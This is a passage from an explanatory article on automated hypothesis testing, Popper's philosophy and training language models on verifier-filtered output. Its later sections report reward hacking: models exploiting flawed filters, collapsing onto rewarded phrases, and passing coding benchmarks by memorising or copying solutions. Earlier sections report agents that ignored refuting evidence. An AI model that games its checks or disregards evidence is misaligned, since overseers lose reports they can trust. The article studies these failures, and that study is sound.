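The table shows Huang and colleagues' example for ZAP70. The individual e-values and the product after the third round follow from the formula, and the other figures are theirs.

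| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between the ZAP70 protein and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and of interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Genetic variants that affect both ZAP70 and interleukin-2 activity | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
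| 4 | Links between rare ZAP70 variants and immune traits related to interleukin-2 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no p-value. Huang and colleagues write that POPPER records such attempts and moves on, but their final product of 30.78 makes sense only if the failed test contributed a factor of 0.5, as a p-value of 1 would. Without that factor, the product would be about 61. Both figures are above 10, so POPPER validates the hypothesis either way.

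### How accurate is it?

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on hypotheses from published research in six fields (DiscoveryBench) and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They randomly shuffled the columns of the data to create cases where the null hypothesis was true. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and set α to 10 percent. Each cell below shows what percentage of false hypotheses the system validated, then what percentage of true ones.

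| System | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 / 63.8 | 8.2 / 58.0 | 8.5 / 59.1 |
| With Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1 / 74.1 | 26.4 / 80.0 | 17.3 / 65.0 |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4 / 61.0 | 34.0 / 89.7 | 30.0 / 71.7 |
| With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0 / 84.4 | 78.0 / 83.5 | not tested |

Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody stops early because the results look good. POPPER's tests meet neither condition, and Fisher's method validated two to three times as many false hypotheses. The result for Haiku shows that e-values do not protect against bad tests. The mathematical guarantee holds only if every p-value is valid and every test is relevant, and both depend on the language model's work.

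Three of the researchers checked 90 proposed tests by hand and judged 77 percent of them strongly relevant, somewhat fewer than the relevance checker did. They also used a language model to sort 128 failures by cause. The most common cause was a misread p-value, at 36 percent. In 17 percent, the tested effect could have been present even if the main hypothesis was false.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also tested 18 hypotheses about interleukin-2, two each. POPPER's error rates did not differ significantly from theirs, and it worked 9.7 times faster. This is weak evidence that POPPER matches experts. Only nine of the hypotheses were false, so each mistake on one of them changed the false-positive rate by 11 percentage points. Two of the nine people also described themselves as beginners in statistical testing.

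As with any filter, the share of validated hypotheses that are true depends on the share of candidates that are true. At POPPER's true-positive and false-positive rates for interleukin-2, 88 percent of validated hypotheses would be true if half of the candidates were, but only 27 percent if one in twenty were. Huang and colleagues advise caution about treating validated hypotheses as true discoveries.

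Shuffling also removes a common source of error, the many associations in real data that exist for some reason other than the hypothesis. The false-positive rates therefore show how often POPPER errs because of chance or a faulty analysis, but give little indication of how often it would err because of a genuine but irrelevant association.

### Which hypothesis is at risk?

In Popper's cycle, a test can refute the scientist's own conjecture, but in POPPER it can refute only the null hypothesis. For example, to test whether ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, the system assumes that certain effects will be absent if it does not. When the system finds such an effect, it rejects the null hypothesis and calls the original hypothesis validated.

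No result can refute the original hypothesis. The first ZAP70 test found no sign of the expected contact between proteins, but this only halved the product, and two later results outweighed it. In another example, the design agent wrote that a lack of correlation between two genes would help to falsify the main hypothesis, but no step in the procedure would use the result that way.

Under the paper's definitions, a hypothesis is merely "unvalidated" when POPPER reaches its limit without enough evidence. But the language model that writes the final summary is instructed to report the hypothesis as false whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis. On the interleukin-2 set, 42 percent of the true hypotheses would be reported as false. Popper would not have accepted this reasoning, because failing to find an effect in a few tests does not refute the claim that it exists.

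The procedure is closer to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of statistical tests, developed around 1930. They treated a test as a rule for deciding between two hypotheses and judged it by how often it makes each kind of error. POPPER fits this description because α limits one kind of error, and Huang and colleagues report how often the other occurs. People often equate Neyman and Pearson's approach with Popper's. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), for instance, presents statistical hypothesis testing as the practical form of Popper's doctrine.

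The psychologist Paul Meehl explained in 1967 why the difference matters. Better measurements make a test harder to pass when a physicist's theory predicts an exact value, but easier when a psychologist's theory predicts only that some difference exists, because almost any two groups differ slightly and a large enough sample will reveal it. Similarly, in biological databases with millions of records, it is easy to reject the claim that two genes are completely unrelated.

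The name POPPER is partly apt. Buchholz and Raidl note that Popper's simple account of refutation does not cover claims about probability, because no series of coin tosses strictly contradicts the claim that a coin is fair. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out, and a significance threshold is an agreement of this kind. POPPER is also designed to refute a null hypothesis with several different tests. But nobody proposes the null hypothesis as a bold conjecture. In a summary for general readers, Huang and colleagues write that a hypothesis becomes "more trustworthy" if it survives POPPER's tests. In the actual procedure, the hypothesis succeeds when its null hypothesis is rejected. In any case, Popper denied that surviving tests gives a reason to trust a hypothesis.

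A more Popperian test would start with a prediction whose failure would count against the hypothesis. For example, if ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, switching the gene off in immune cells should change their interleukin-2 output by at least some stated amount. Huang and colleagues' answer key came from experiments of this general kind, but POPPER has so far only analysed stored data.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Popper's logic to a different kind of hypothesis, the developers' claim that their algorithm predicts what they intended it to predict. The procedure is meant to have a high probability of detecting when that claim is false.

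### When a test fails, what is to blame?

Predictions rarely follow from a theory without auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and the samples are clean. If a theory and an auxiliary assumption together imply a prediction that turns out to be false, logic shows only that at least one of them is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed this out in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later argued that people can protect any statement from refutation by changing enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the *Duhem–Quine problem*.

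Norton shows that even Einstein, Popper's favourite scientist, did not simply accept refutations. In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller reported experiments that contradicted special relativity. Einstein agreed that the theory could not survive if Miller was right, but said he would bet on a fault in the experiments. In 1913 he had calculated that a first version of his theory of gravity explained only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's theory. He kept working on that version for two more years.

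Popper's colleague and critic Imre Lakatos tried to separate reasonable persistence with a theory from evasion. He argued that scientists may change an auxiliary assumption if the change leads to new predictions, but not if it only removes the contradiction. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed another planet, whose predicted position led observers to Neptune.

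Automated systems run into the same problem. In one of POPPER's trials, the execution agent wrongly concluded that the gene LCP2 was missing from the data. The hypothesis about LCP2 was true, and POPPER validated it after further tests. A rule of discarding a hypothesis after one failure would have rejected this true claim because of a faulty search, so POPPER's leniency has a practical justification.

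Faulty assumptions can go unnoticed. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an agent that tried to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene, by grouping genes by the first letters of their names. Every gene starting with CD, for example, counted as one family. Other agents later audited the work and found the mistake, which had compromised the conclusions of a whole round of tests. No result, for or against the hypothesis, would have been evidence about real paralogs.

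*EvoBelief* (2026), a system in which agents form and test beliefs about their surroundings, deals with one class of these errors in advance by excluding results caused by the testing software, such as interface errors. The exclusion applies both when agents form hypotheses and when they settle them, which makes it harder to use as an excuse for dismissing unwelcome results.

An agent can also ignore a refutation without blaming anything else. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight areas of science with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Of the records the researchers examined, agents revised a belief after a refutation in 26 percent, ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 percent, and stated hypotheses they never tested in 53 percent. Giving the agents part of a successful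 earlier run helped little on the hardest tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, labelled the steps in each record, so these percentages depend on the accuracy of its labels.

Other studies report similar behaviour. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) reports that about a quarter of an agent's failures on two benchmarks came from keeping a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system that records every change in an agent's confidence. Every hypothesis that started with confidence above 0.7 ended up "supported". The agent may have judged well from the start, but the same result would also occur if the tests were too weak to reject hypotheses the agent favoured.

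POPPER has an advantage here because it uses a fixed calculation to determine when there is enough evidence. The language model still influences the outcome by choosing the tests and analyses, but it cannot simply ignore a bad result.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a repair that keeps Popper's emphasis on hard tests and makes it more exact. As *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) sets out her definition, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if two conditions hold:

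- The hypothesis agrees with the data.
- If the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have passed.

Severity depends on the exact claim as well as the test. Suppose a drug lowers a measurement by an estimated 2.5 units, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 1. If the drug had no effect, an estimate at least this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so the claim that the drug has some effect passes with a severity of about 99 percent. The severity is 93 percent for the claim that the effect exceeds 1 unit, and only 69 percent for the claim that it exceeds 2 units. A significant result can therefore be strong evidence that a drug has some effect without being strong evidence that the effect is large.

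The second ZAP70 test shows the difference between significance and severity. ZAP70 is active mainly in certain immune cells, including the T cells that make most interleukin-2. Tissues with more T cells will tend to show more activity from both ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway, whether or not ZAP70 regulates anything, so the hypothesis could easily have passed this test even if it were false. The p-value of 0.0088 makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it is not evidence against the T-cell explanation. The conclusion is correct, since immunologists know that ZAP70 carries the signal that leads T cells to produce interleukin-2, but the test provided little evidence for it.

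Mayo's approach also helps with the Duhem–Quine problem, because researchers can test the auxiliary assumptions one at a time. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) gives an example from a physical laboratory. One set of measurements met all ten accuracy criteria that the agents had fixed beforehand but failed separate checks on the experiment itself. The agents recorded the result as inconclusive and changed how they took measurements, without relaxing the criteria. The data met Mayo's first condition, but the failed checks left the second in doubt.

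Her second condition also explains why the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot test it. If an agent builds a hypothesis to fit certain data, the hypothesis will agree with them whether or not it is true. EvoBelief therefore accepts only an independent later occurrence as validation. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that store lessons from past tasks. The agent keeps a lesson only if new test cases show that it helps on the intended tasks, seldom fails, and does little harm elsewhere. With enough test cases, the method limits the probability of keeping a lesson that doesn't meet these standards.

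Whether severity is sufficient remains disputed. Mayo does not use the probability that a hypothesis was true before the test, whereas *The Certainty Bound* (2026) argues that accepting a hypothesis is justified only when the test is powerful enough relative to that prior probability. Someone testing a single theory may reasonably say that it has no meaningful prior probability, because it was not drawn from a population with a known share of true members. This defence is less convincing for a system that tests thousands of generated hypotheses, because the share of true ones is a real quantity, and a lower share can reduce precision from 88 to 27 percent.

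### Can science do without induction?

Norton mainly objects that scientists reason inductively all the time, and that a simple cycle of conjecture and refutation cannot replace this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change grades its findings by probability, with terms such as "very likely" for at least 90 percent. The US National Academy of Sciences defended evolution by showing how fossils, anatomy and DNA support it. Both bodies went further than saying that their theories had not yet been refuted.

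He also draws on a 1981 argument by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Governments act on climate predictions because they think the predictions are probably right. Corroboration only describes a theory's past performance, so without induction it gives no reason to rely on the theory's next prediction.

Reichenbach argued in 1935 that Popper used induction without admitting it. The evidence that refutes a theory is itself only probable. Scientists who have rejected one theory also rely on judgements of plausibility to choose the most promising of countless alternatives to test next. Norton adds that even Popper's idea of a risky prediction depends on what scientists had reason to expect without the theory.

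Popper had answers to some of this. He accepted that observation reports are fallible, and held that scientists adopt them by agreement and can retest them if someone doubts them. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he wrote that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory, though nothing guarantees its success. The philosopher Alan Musgrave, who defended Popper's approach, held that surviving severe criticism gives us a reason to believe a theory without showing that the theory is true or probable. David Miller, another defender, thought people do not need positive reasons at all, and can act on whatever proposal has survived criticism.

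These replies have difficulty with rival theories that have also survived criticism. Consider the theory that greenhouse gases warm the planet until 2040 and then stop. It fits every observation so far, so no past test favours the ordinary theory over it. A Popperian can dismiss the rival as an arbitrary complication that nobody has a reason to propose. But to plan for the 2040s, a government must expect the ordinary theory to predict that decade better, and it is hard to see what besides induction could support that expectation.

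*Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) offers a more limited defence of conjecture and refutation. For some kinds of question about the average of a random quantity, a program that keeps revising its answer will almost certainly make only a finite number of errors, but for other kinds no program can do this. The result gives a precise meaning to Popper's hope that criticism leads towards the truth, but a user cannot tell from it whether the latest answer comes after the last error. It also assumes that the data keep coming from the same source, the sort of assumption Hume questioned.

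Builders of automated scientists have generally kept induction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King's group built to study yeast genes. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, then revised the probability it assigned to each. POPPER does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, but its users still need induction to interpret its results. Anyone who expects its 8 percent false-positive rate to hold for a new set of genes is assuming that the new cases will resemble the old ones.

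## What happens when a model is trained or selected on what its filter passes?

Most of the filters described so far leave the generator unchanged. In the film producer example, a program deleted three false sentences, but the language model would make similar mistakes about the next producer. A developer can instead train the model to produce more of what the filter passes. This can make the model more truthful, but it also makes the filter's mistakes more serious. If the filter passes a false claim during training, the model becomes more likely to produce others like it, so the error is no longer limited to one claim.

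### Two ways to feed verdicts back

The simpler method is *fine-tuning on accepted samples*:

1. The model writes several answers to each of many questions.
2. A filter discards the answers that fail.
3. A training program adjusts the model to make the remaining answers more likely.
4. The developer may repeat the process with the adjusted model.

The other method is *reinforcement learning* with automatically checked rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual version:

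1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The filter gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, then moves on to new questions.

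If two of eight answers pass, each of those two has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other six has about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

When a model is rewarded for answers that pass the filter, a right answer earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, where t and f are the filter's acceptance rates for true and false claims. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies includes an analysis in which the speed of learning is proportional to t − f. The analysis assumes that the filter's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right. If t equals f, the model learns nothing about truth, and if f is larger, it learns to give wrong answers.

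Random errors matter less in repeated training than in a single check. The earlier filter, which passes 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, raised the share of right answers from 5 percent to a third. If the model learned to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, a third of its next answers would be right, and filtering them would raise that share to 83 percent. Another round of training and filtering would raise it to 98 percent. This calculation fails if the same false claims pass every time.

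### Fine-tuning on claims that pass

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared training texts for three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The topics were biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. Some text came from Wikipedia and some from the model itself, which wrote about each topic ten times. The researchers split the model's text into claims and tried two filters. The external filter kept claims that the topic's reference document supported. The internal filter used a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it processes a claim to predict whether the claim is true.

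Another model then joined the surviving claims into new training text. If none survived, the training text became an admission of ignorance or a refusal. Because short answers tend to be more accurate, each method kept the same number of claims. The table shows how the model Mistral-7B then performed on biographies of people who were not in the training set.

| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per biography | Biographies declined |
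|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own filtered text worked better than training on Wikipedia, even though the filtered text contained more errors. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia includes facts the model has not learned, and that training on them encourages it to make claims about unfamiliar subjects. Training on correct plot summaries made two of the three models less accurate about plots than they were with no extra training.

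The internal filter did better than the external one in every combination of model and topic, by up to 8 percentage points. The scoring should have favoured the external filter, because the checking program it used also scored the final results. However, the internal filter also depended on documents, since the researchers trained its probe on claims the external filter had labelled.

Much of the improvement came from saying less, since even random selection raised the supported share from 29.6 to 53.4 percent. With the internal filter, unsupported claims fell from about 44 to 2.5 per biography, but supported claims also fell, from about 19 to 8. These are rough estimates from multiplying the averages in the table. The model had become better at leaving out what it did not know, but it had not learned new facts about these people.

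This caution partly transferred to other subjects. After Mistral was trained only on plots, its biographies were 68.6 percent supported, though it declined to write 44.5 percent of those requested. Most other combinations also did better than the untrained model. One exception was Llama-2, which did slightly worse on plots after training on medical terms.

### Rewarding facts and admissions of ignorance

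Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, with a faster version of VeriScore as the filter. If an answer contains T claims, of which Google results support F, its reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the weights λ and μ. The results in the table are averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original's.

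| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the highest factual scores but the least preferred answers, because the model added true statements barely related to the question. In an early experiment, a model that was uncertain about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave a long, accurate account of immigration law. Adding the preference term largely fixed this. The final evaluation used different models from those used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned the quirks of one judge. But no person checked the answers, and training and evaluation both used VeriScore's method.

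Other factual rewards avoid some of this computation or complexity. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that passes or fails each answer as a whole after checking it against retrieved text. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces searching during training with a checklist of facts the original model can already state correctly and a trained model that scores truthfulness.

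A reward can also encourage a model to say it doesn't know, which the usual benchmark scoring discourages. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a false answer, so when a group of sampled responses contains one of each, training favours declining. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the model soon almost never declined.

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for declining to answer. Answering then has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2, which is 50 percent when *a* is 0 and 75 percent when *a* is 0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining can substantially reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the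 reward for each question according to how the model's sampled answers turn out. This improved on a fixed reward in 17 of 31 datasets without reducing accuracy.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Stronger selection on an imperfect score can keep raising the score while true quality levels off or falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. It can happen without training, when a system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

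Suppose half of a generator's answers are right and score 9, 49 percent are wrong and score 5, and 1 percent are wrong but so persuasive that they score 10. The system returns a right answer if the sample includes at least one right answer and no persuasive wrong one, which happens with probability

0.99^n − 0.49^n.

Accuracy is 50 percent with one answer and 93 percent with six. With 100 answers it falls to 37 percent, because the sample usually includes a persuasive wrong answer. The average score of the returned answer still rises, from 7.1 with one answer to 9.0 with six and 9.6 with 100.

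In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation using a second trained model as the standard of true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where true quality starts to fall the *hacking threshold*, which is six answers in the example above. It describes four patterns as selection grows stronger: quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper also proposes Best-of-Poisson, a sampling method that gives finer control over the strength of selection. An operator still needs an independent measure of quality to find the threshold.

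*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering scores where they are least certain, which is called pessimism. On school arithmetic problems, ordinary selection improved and then got worse as n increased, but pessimistic selection kept improving. Pessimism helps only when the filter can detect that a score is uncertain, so it may miss a common misconception that looks ordinary.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) observed over-optimisation during training on a task where they could calculate the true score exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program's rules determine which features of the request mattered, and the true score measured how accurately each explanation identified them. Training on the true score raised its average from 0.731 to 0.871.

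They then trained the model with a flawed filter that checked only whether the listed features were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding features can never make an explanation fail this test, so the model learned to list unnecessary ones. In one case it listed eight features when only three mattered. Its score on the flawed filter reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667. In further experiments, this filter always did worse than the exact measure, though the gap varied considerably.

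### Tests that reject correct programs

Even tests written by programmers can measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that are based on real changes to open-source software and that experts had reviewed for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The audited tasks were unusually difficult, so this rate does not apply to the whole set, but it implies that at least 16 percent of the 500 are flawed.

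In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a correct program that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked repairs to two others.

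Such tests favour models that have memorised the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one required an unstated parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had added this parameter around that version. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or task descriptions.

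OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated process with a final human review identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an informal independent audit, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

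The best models passed 80.3 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30 percent of those tasks are broken, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, this was the engineers' most common complaint. Models can also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models found solutions in the projects' change histories.

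These sets measure finished models, but developers train models on similar tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirmed that 324 rewarded solutions in one collection of training data were wrong. It also found two tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so a program could pass without addressing the problem.

### Wasted answers and bad lessons

A false negative in training discards a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that mathematical checkers had rejected, 38.5 percent of which were correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* traced most of the errors it found to a full stop or line break at the end of the answer. A model can learn to avoid such consistent errors by formatting its answers differently. Other false negatives are harder to avoid. One verifier without an answer key rejected 49 percent of correct answers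 to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. Training with such a filter would withhold rewards for many correct answers to the problems from which the model has most to learn.

False positives are most harmful when the model can reliably produce them. Suppose half of the false claims that pass the earlier filter would pass every time, and the filter's other errors are random. Repeated filtering and training would raise the share of true claims from 5 to about 47 percent in two rounds. The share would then fall to 27 percent after twenty rounds, because true claims pass only 95 percent of the time while the persistent false claims always pass.

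Experiments show a similar difference between random and exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study that reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent when the rewards were correct. But in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), training collapsed when a filter wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a correct filter. When the word earned the false reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

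Real filters can fail in the same way. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language-model judge tended to approve phrases that often introduce reasoning. After training, 94 percent of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

Natural false positives can also be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained two groups of models on the same 250 programming tasks, rewarding one group with the original tests and the other with a much larger set. The original tests inflated the rewards by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the suspect programs they accepted were wrong. Yet on new tasks, the two groups' pass rates differed by only 0.2 points. The wrong programs were already typical of the untrained model and did not become more common during training, perhaps because no single trick worked across many tasks. The models were small and trained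 for only 400 steps, so a larger or longer-trained model might find such a trick.

For random errors, it is less clear whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which false positives were somewhat worse when t − f was the same, while Arunkumar and colleagues cite an arithmetic experiment in which false negatives were worse.

### Repeated training on synthetic data

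Developers also train new models on *synthetic data*, which is text or images that earlier models produced. If they do this repeatedly without filtering, errors can accumulate and the output can become less varied, a process called *model collapse*. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can prevent this by bringing in outside information.

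The theory concerns linear regression, where the model estimates a list of numbers θ* that relates inputs to outputs. The filter uses an approximation of θ*, represented by a ball with centre θ_c and radius r. It accepts a synthetic example if the output is close enough to θ_c's prediction. In each round, the model generates examples, the filter removes some, and the model re-estimates θ* from the rest.

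The first theorem concerns a single round. Filtering reduces random error but pulls the estimate towards θ_c, so the result improves only if θ_c is close to the truth and enough synthetic examples remain. The second describes what happens over many rounds. If θₖ is the estimate after k rounds, then for some number ρ between 0 and 1,

expected ‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) × expected ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise.

The noise term disappears if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit. The estimate then approaches θ_c, whether or not θ_c is the true value. For example, suppose the true value is 10, the filter's centre θ_c is 11 and the model starts at 8. Training first moves the estimate closer to 10, then past it to 11. A stricter filter, with a smaller r, moves the estimate to 11 faster.

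The theorems assume that the true relationship is linear with normally distributed noise, that θ* lies inside the filter's ball, and that the initial data cover every direction well. The researchers also choose the synthetic inputs so that each direction keeps the same number of examples. Language does not meet these conditions, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have a single true model to recover.

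They therefore also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds on the synthetic images that a filter rated most realistic. With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. The filter's choices had given the generator information about real images it had never seen. With filters trained on fewer real images, improvement stopped earlier or reversed.

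## What does a test against external reality require?

When a language model writes a program, running the program tests it directly. If the output is wrong, the model can rule out that program and try again. Fa and Culjak argue that data analysis lacks this safeguard. An agent that reanalyses a health survey learns whether its calculation runs and what number it produces, but the calculation collects no new evidence about the past illnesses and habits behind the records. Repeated analyses can therefore add to the conclusions that someone could defend, rather than rule out wrong ones. Fa and Culjak want people to treat whatever an agent concludes from existing data as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

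The two agents that reached opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression illustrate the problem, but their estimates conflict less than their conclusions do, because the second agent's margin of error included the first agent's estimate. Both estimates are also tiny. Even the larger one implies a difference of less than a quarter of a point, on a scale from 0 to 27, between people whose vitamin D levels differ by 50 nanomoles.

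The prompts explain much of the disagreement. Fa and Culjak told each agent which result to aim for and let it try one more analysis if the first didn't produce that result. The agent looking for a link had to use the survey's weights, which correct for groups that the survey over- or under-represents, and to adjust for factors such as income, education and body mass. The agent looking for no link had to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. The demonstration shows how easily someone can get a chosen conclusion from an agent, but not how often an agent would go wrong when asked a neutral question.

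Neither analysis could show whether low vitamin D causes depression. Depressed people may, for instance, spend less time outdoors and so make less vitamin D. A trial can rule this out by assigning the vitamin at random. An American trial published in 2020 gave more than 18,000 adults aged 50 or over either vitamin D or a placebo for about five years, and found no significant difference in depression.

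Fa and Culjak go too far when they call experiments the only means of narrowing down hypotheses. Old records can also refute a claim. Records that nobody consulted in forming the claim can test it much as new records would, because what matters is whether the outcome could have gone against the claim.

### Outcomes independent of the generator

A generator should not have seen the answer before the test. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows how hard this is to ensure. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the lab's attempts to make 58 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly so. One program proposed recipes by analogy with published ones. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the product with X-rays, and other programs identified what had formed. If the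 target made up less than half of the product, the system tried another recipe. The researchers reported 41 new compounds from 17 days of work.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later removed one of the 58 compounds, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, and acknowledged in *Author Correction* that it had been in the training data by mistake. Making it therefore didn't test whether the A-Lab could find a recipe for an unfamiliar compound. It could still be good evidence that the compound exists, because a program's training data doesn't change how powders react in a furnace. Whether an outcome is independent depends on which claim it is meant to test.

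### A result that would count against the claim

The A-Lab's critics objected mainly to how the researchers interpreted the X-ray measurements. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share the same positions at random, as in many alloys. The databases list only ordered structures, because the usual calculations cannot represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form, so the researchers had to show that their products were ordered to claim they had made something new.

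If the magnesium and nickel atoms in the target Mg₃NiO₄ were ordered, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak at about 21 degrees. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that the peak is missing. The spacing of the atoms also matches an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Researchers can specify beforehand that a missing peak would count against their claim.

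The A-Lab's researchers instead fitted the pattern with a disordered structure and counted the synthesis as a success. Leeman and colleagues found eight such substitutions among the 36 compounds originally classed as full successes. The A-Lab's researchers had said they would do this when they suspected disorder, and a disordered structure may well describe the powder correctly. But a prediction cannot fail the test if researchers change it whenever the measurement disagrees with it.

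Leeman and colleagues call the general mistake a positive testing strategy, which means looking only for evidence that fits the hypothesis. They recommend checking whether known materials, including leftover ingredients and simpler compounds of the same elements, could also explain the pattern. If the known materials explain it equally well, there is no need to conclude that a new material has formed.

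### An instrument that can detect the difference

Sometimes no X-ray peak could distinguish the A-Lab's target from a known compound. One target contained lead, tin and antimony, with the tin and antimony in separate positions. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally, so this ordered compound and a known disordered one have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's pattern with the known compound and some tin oxide.

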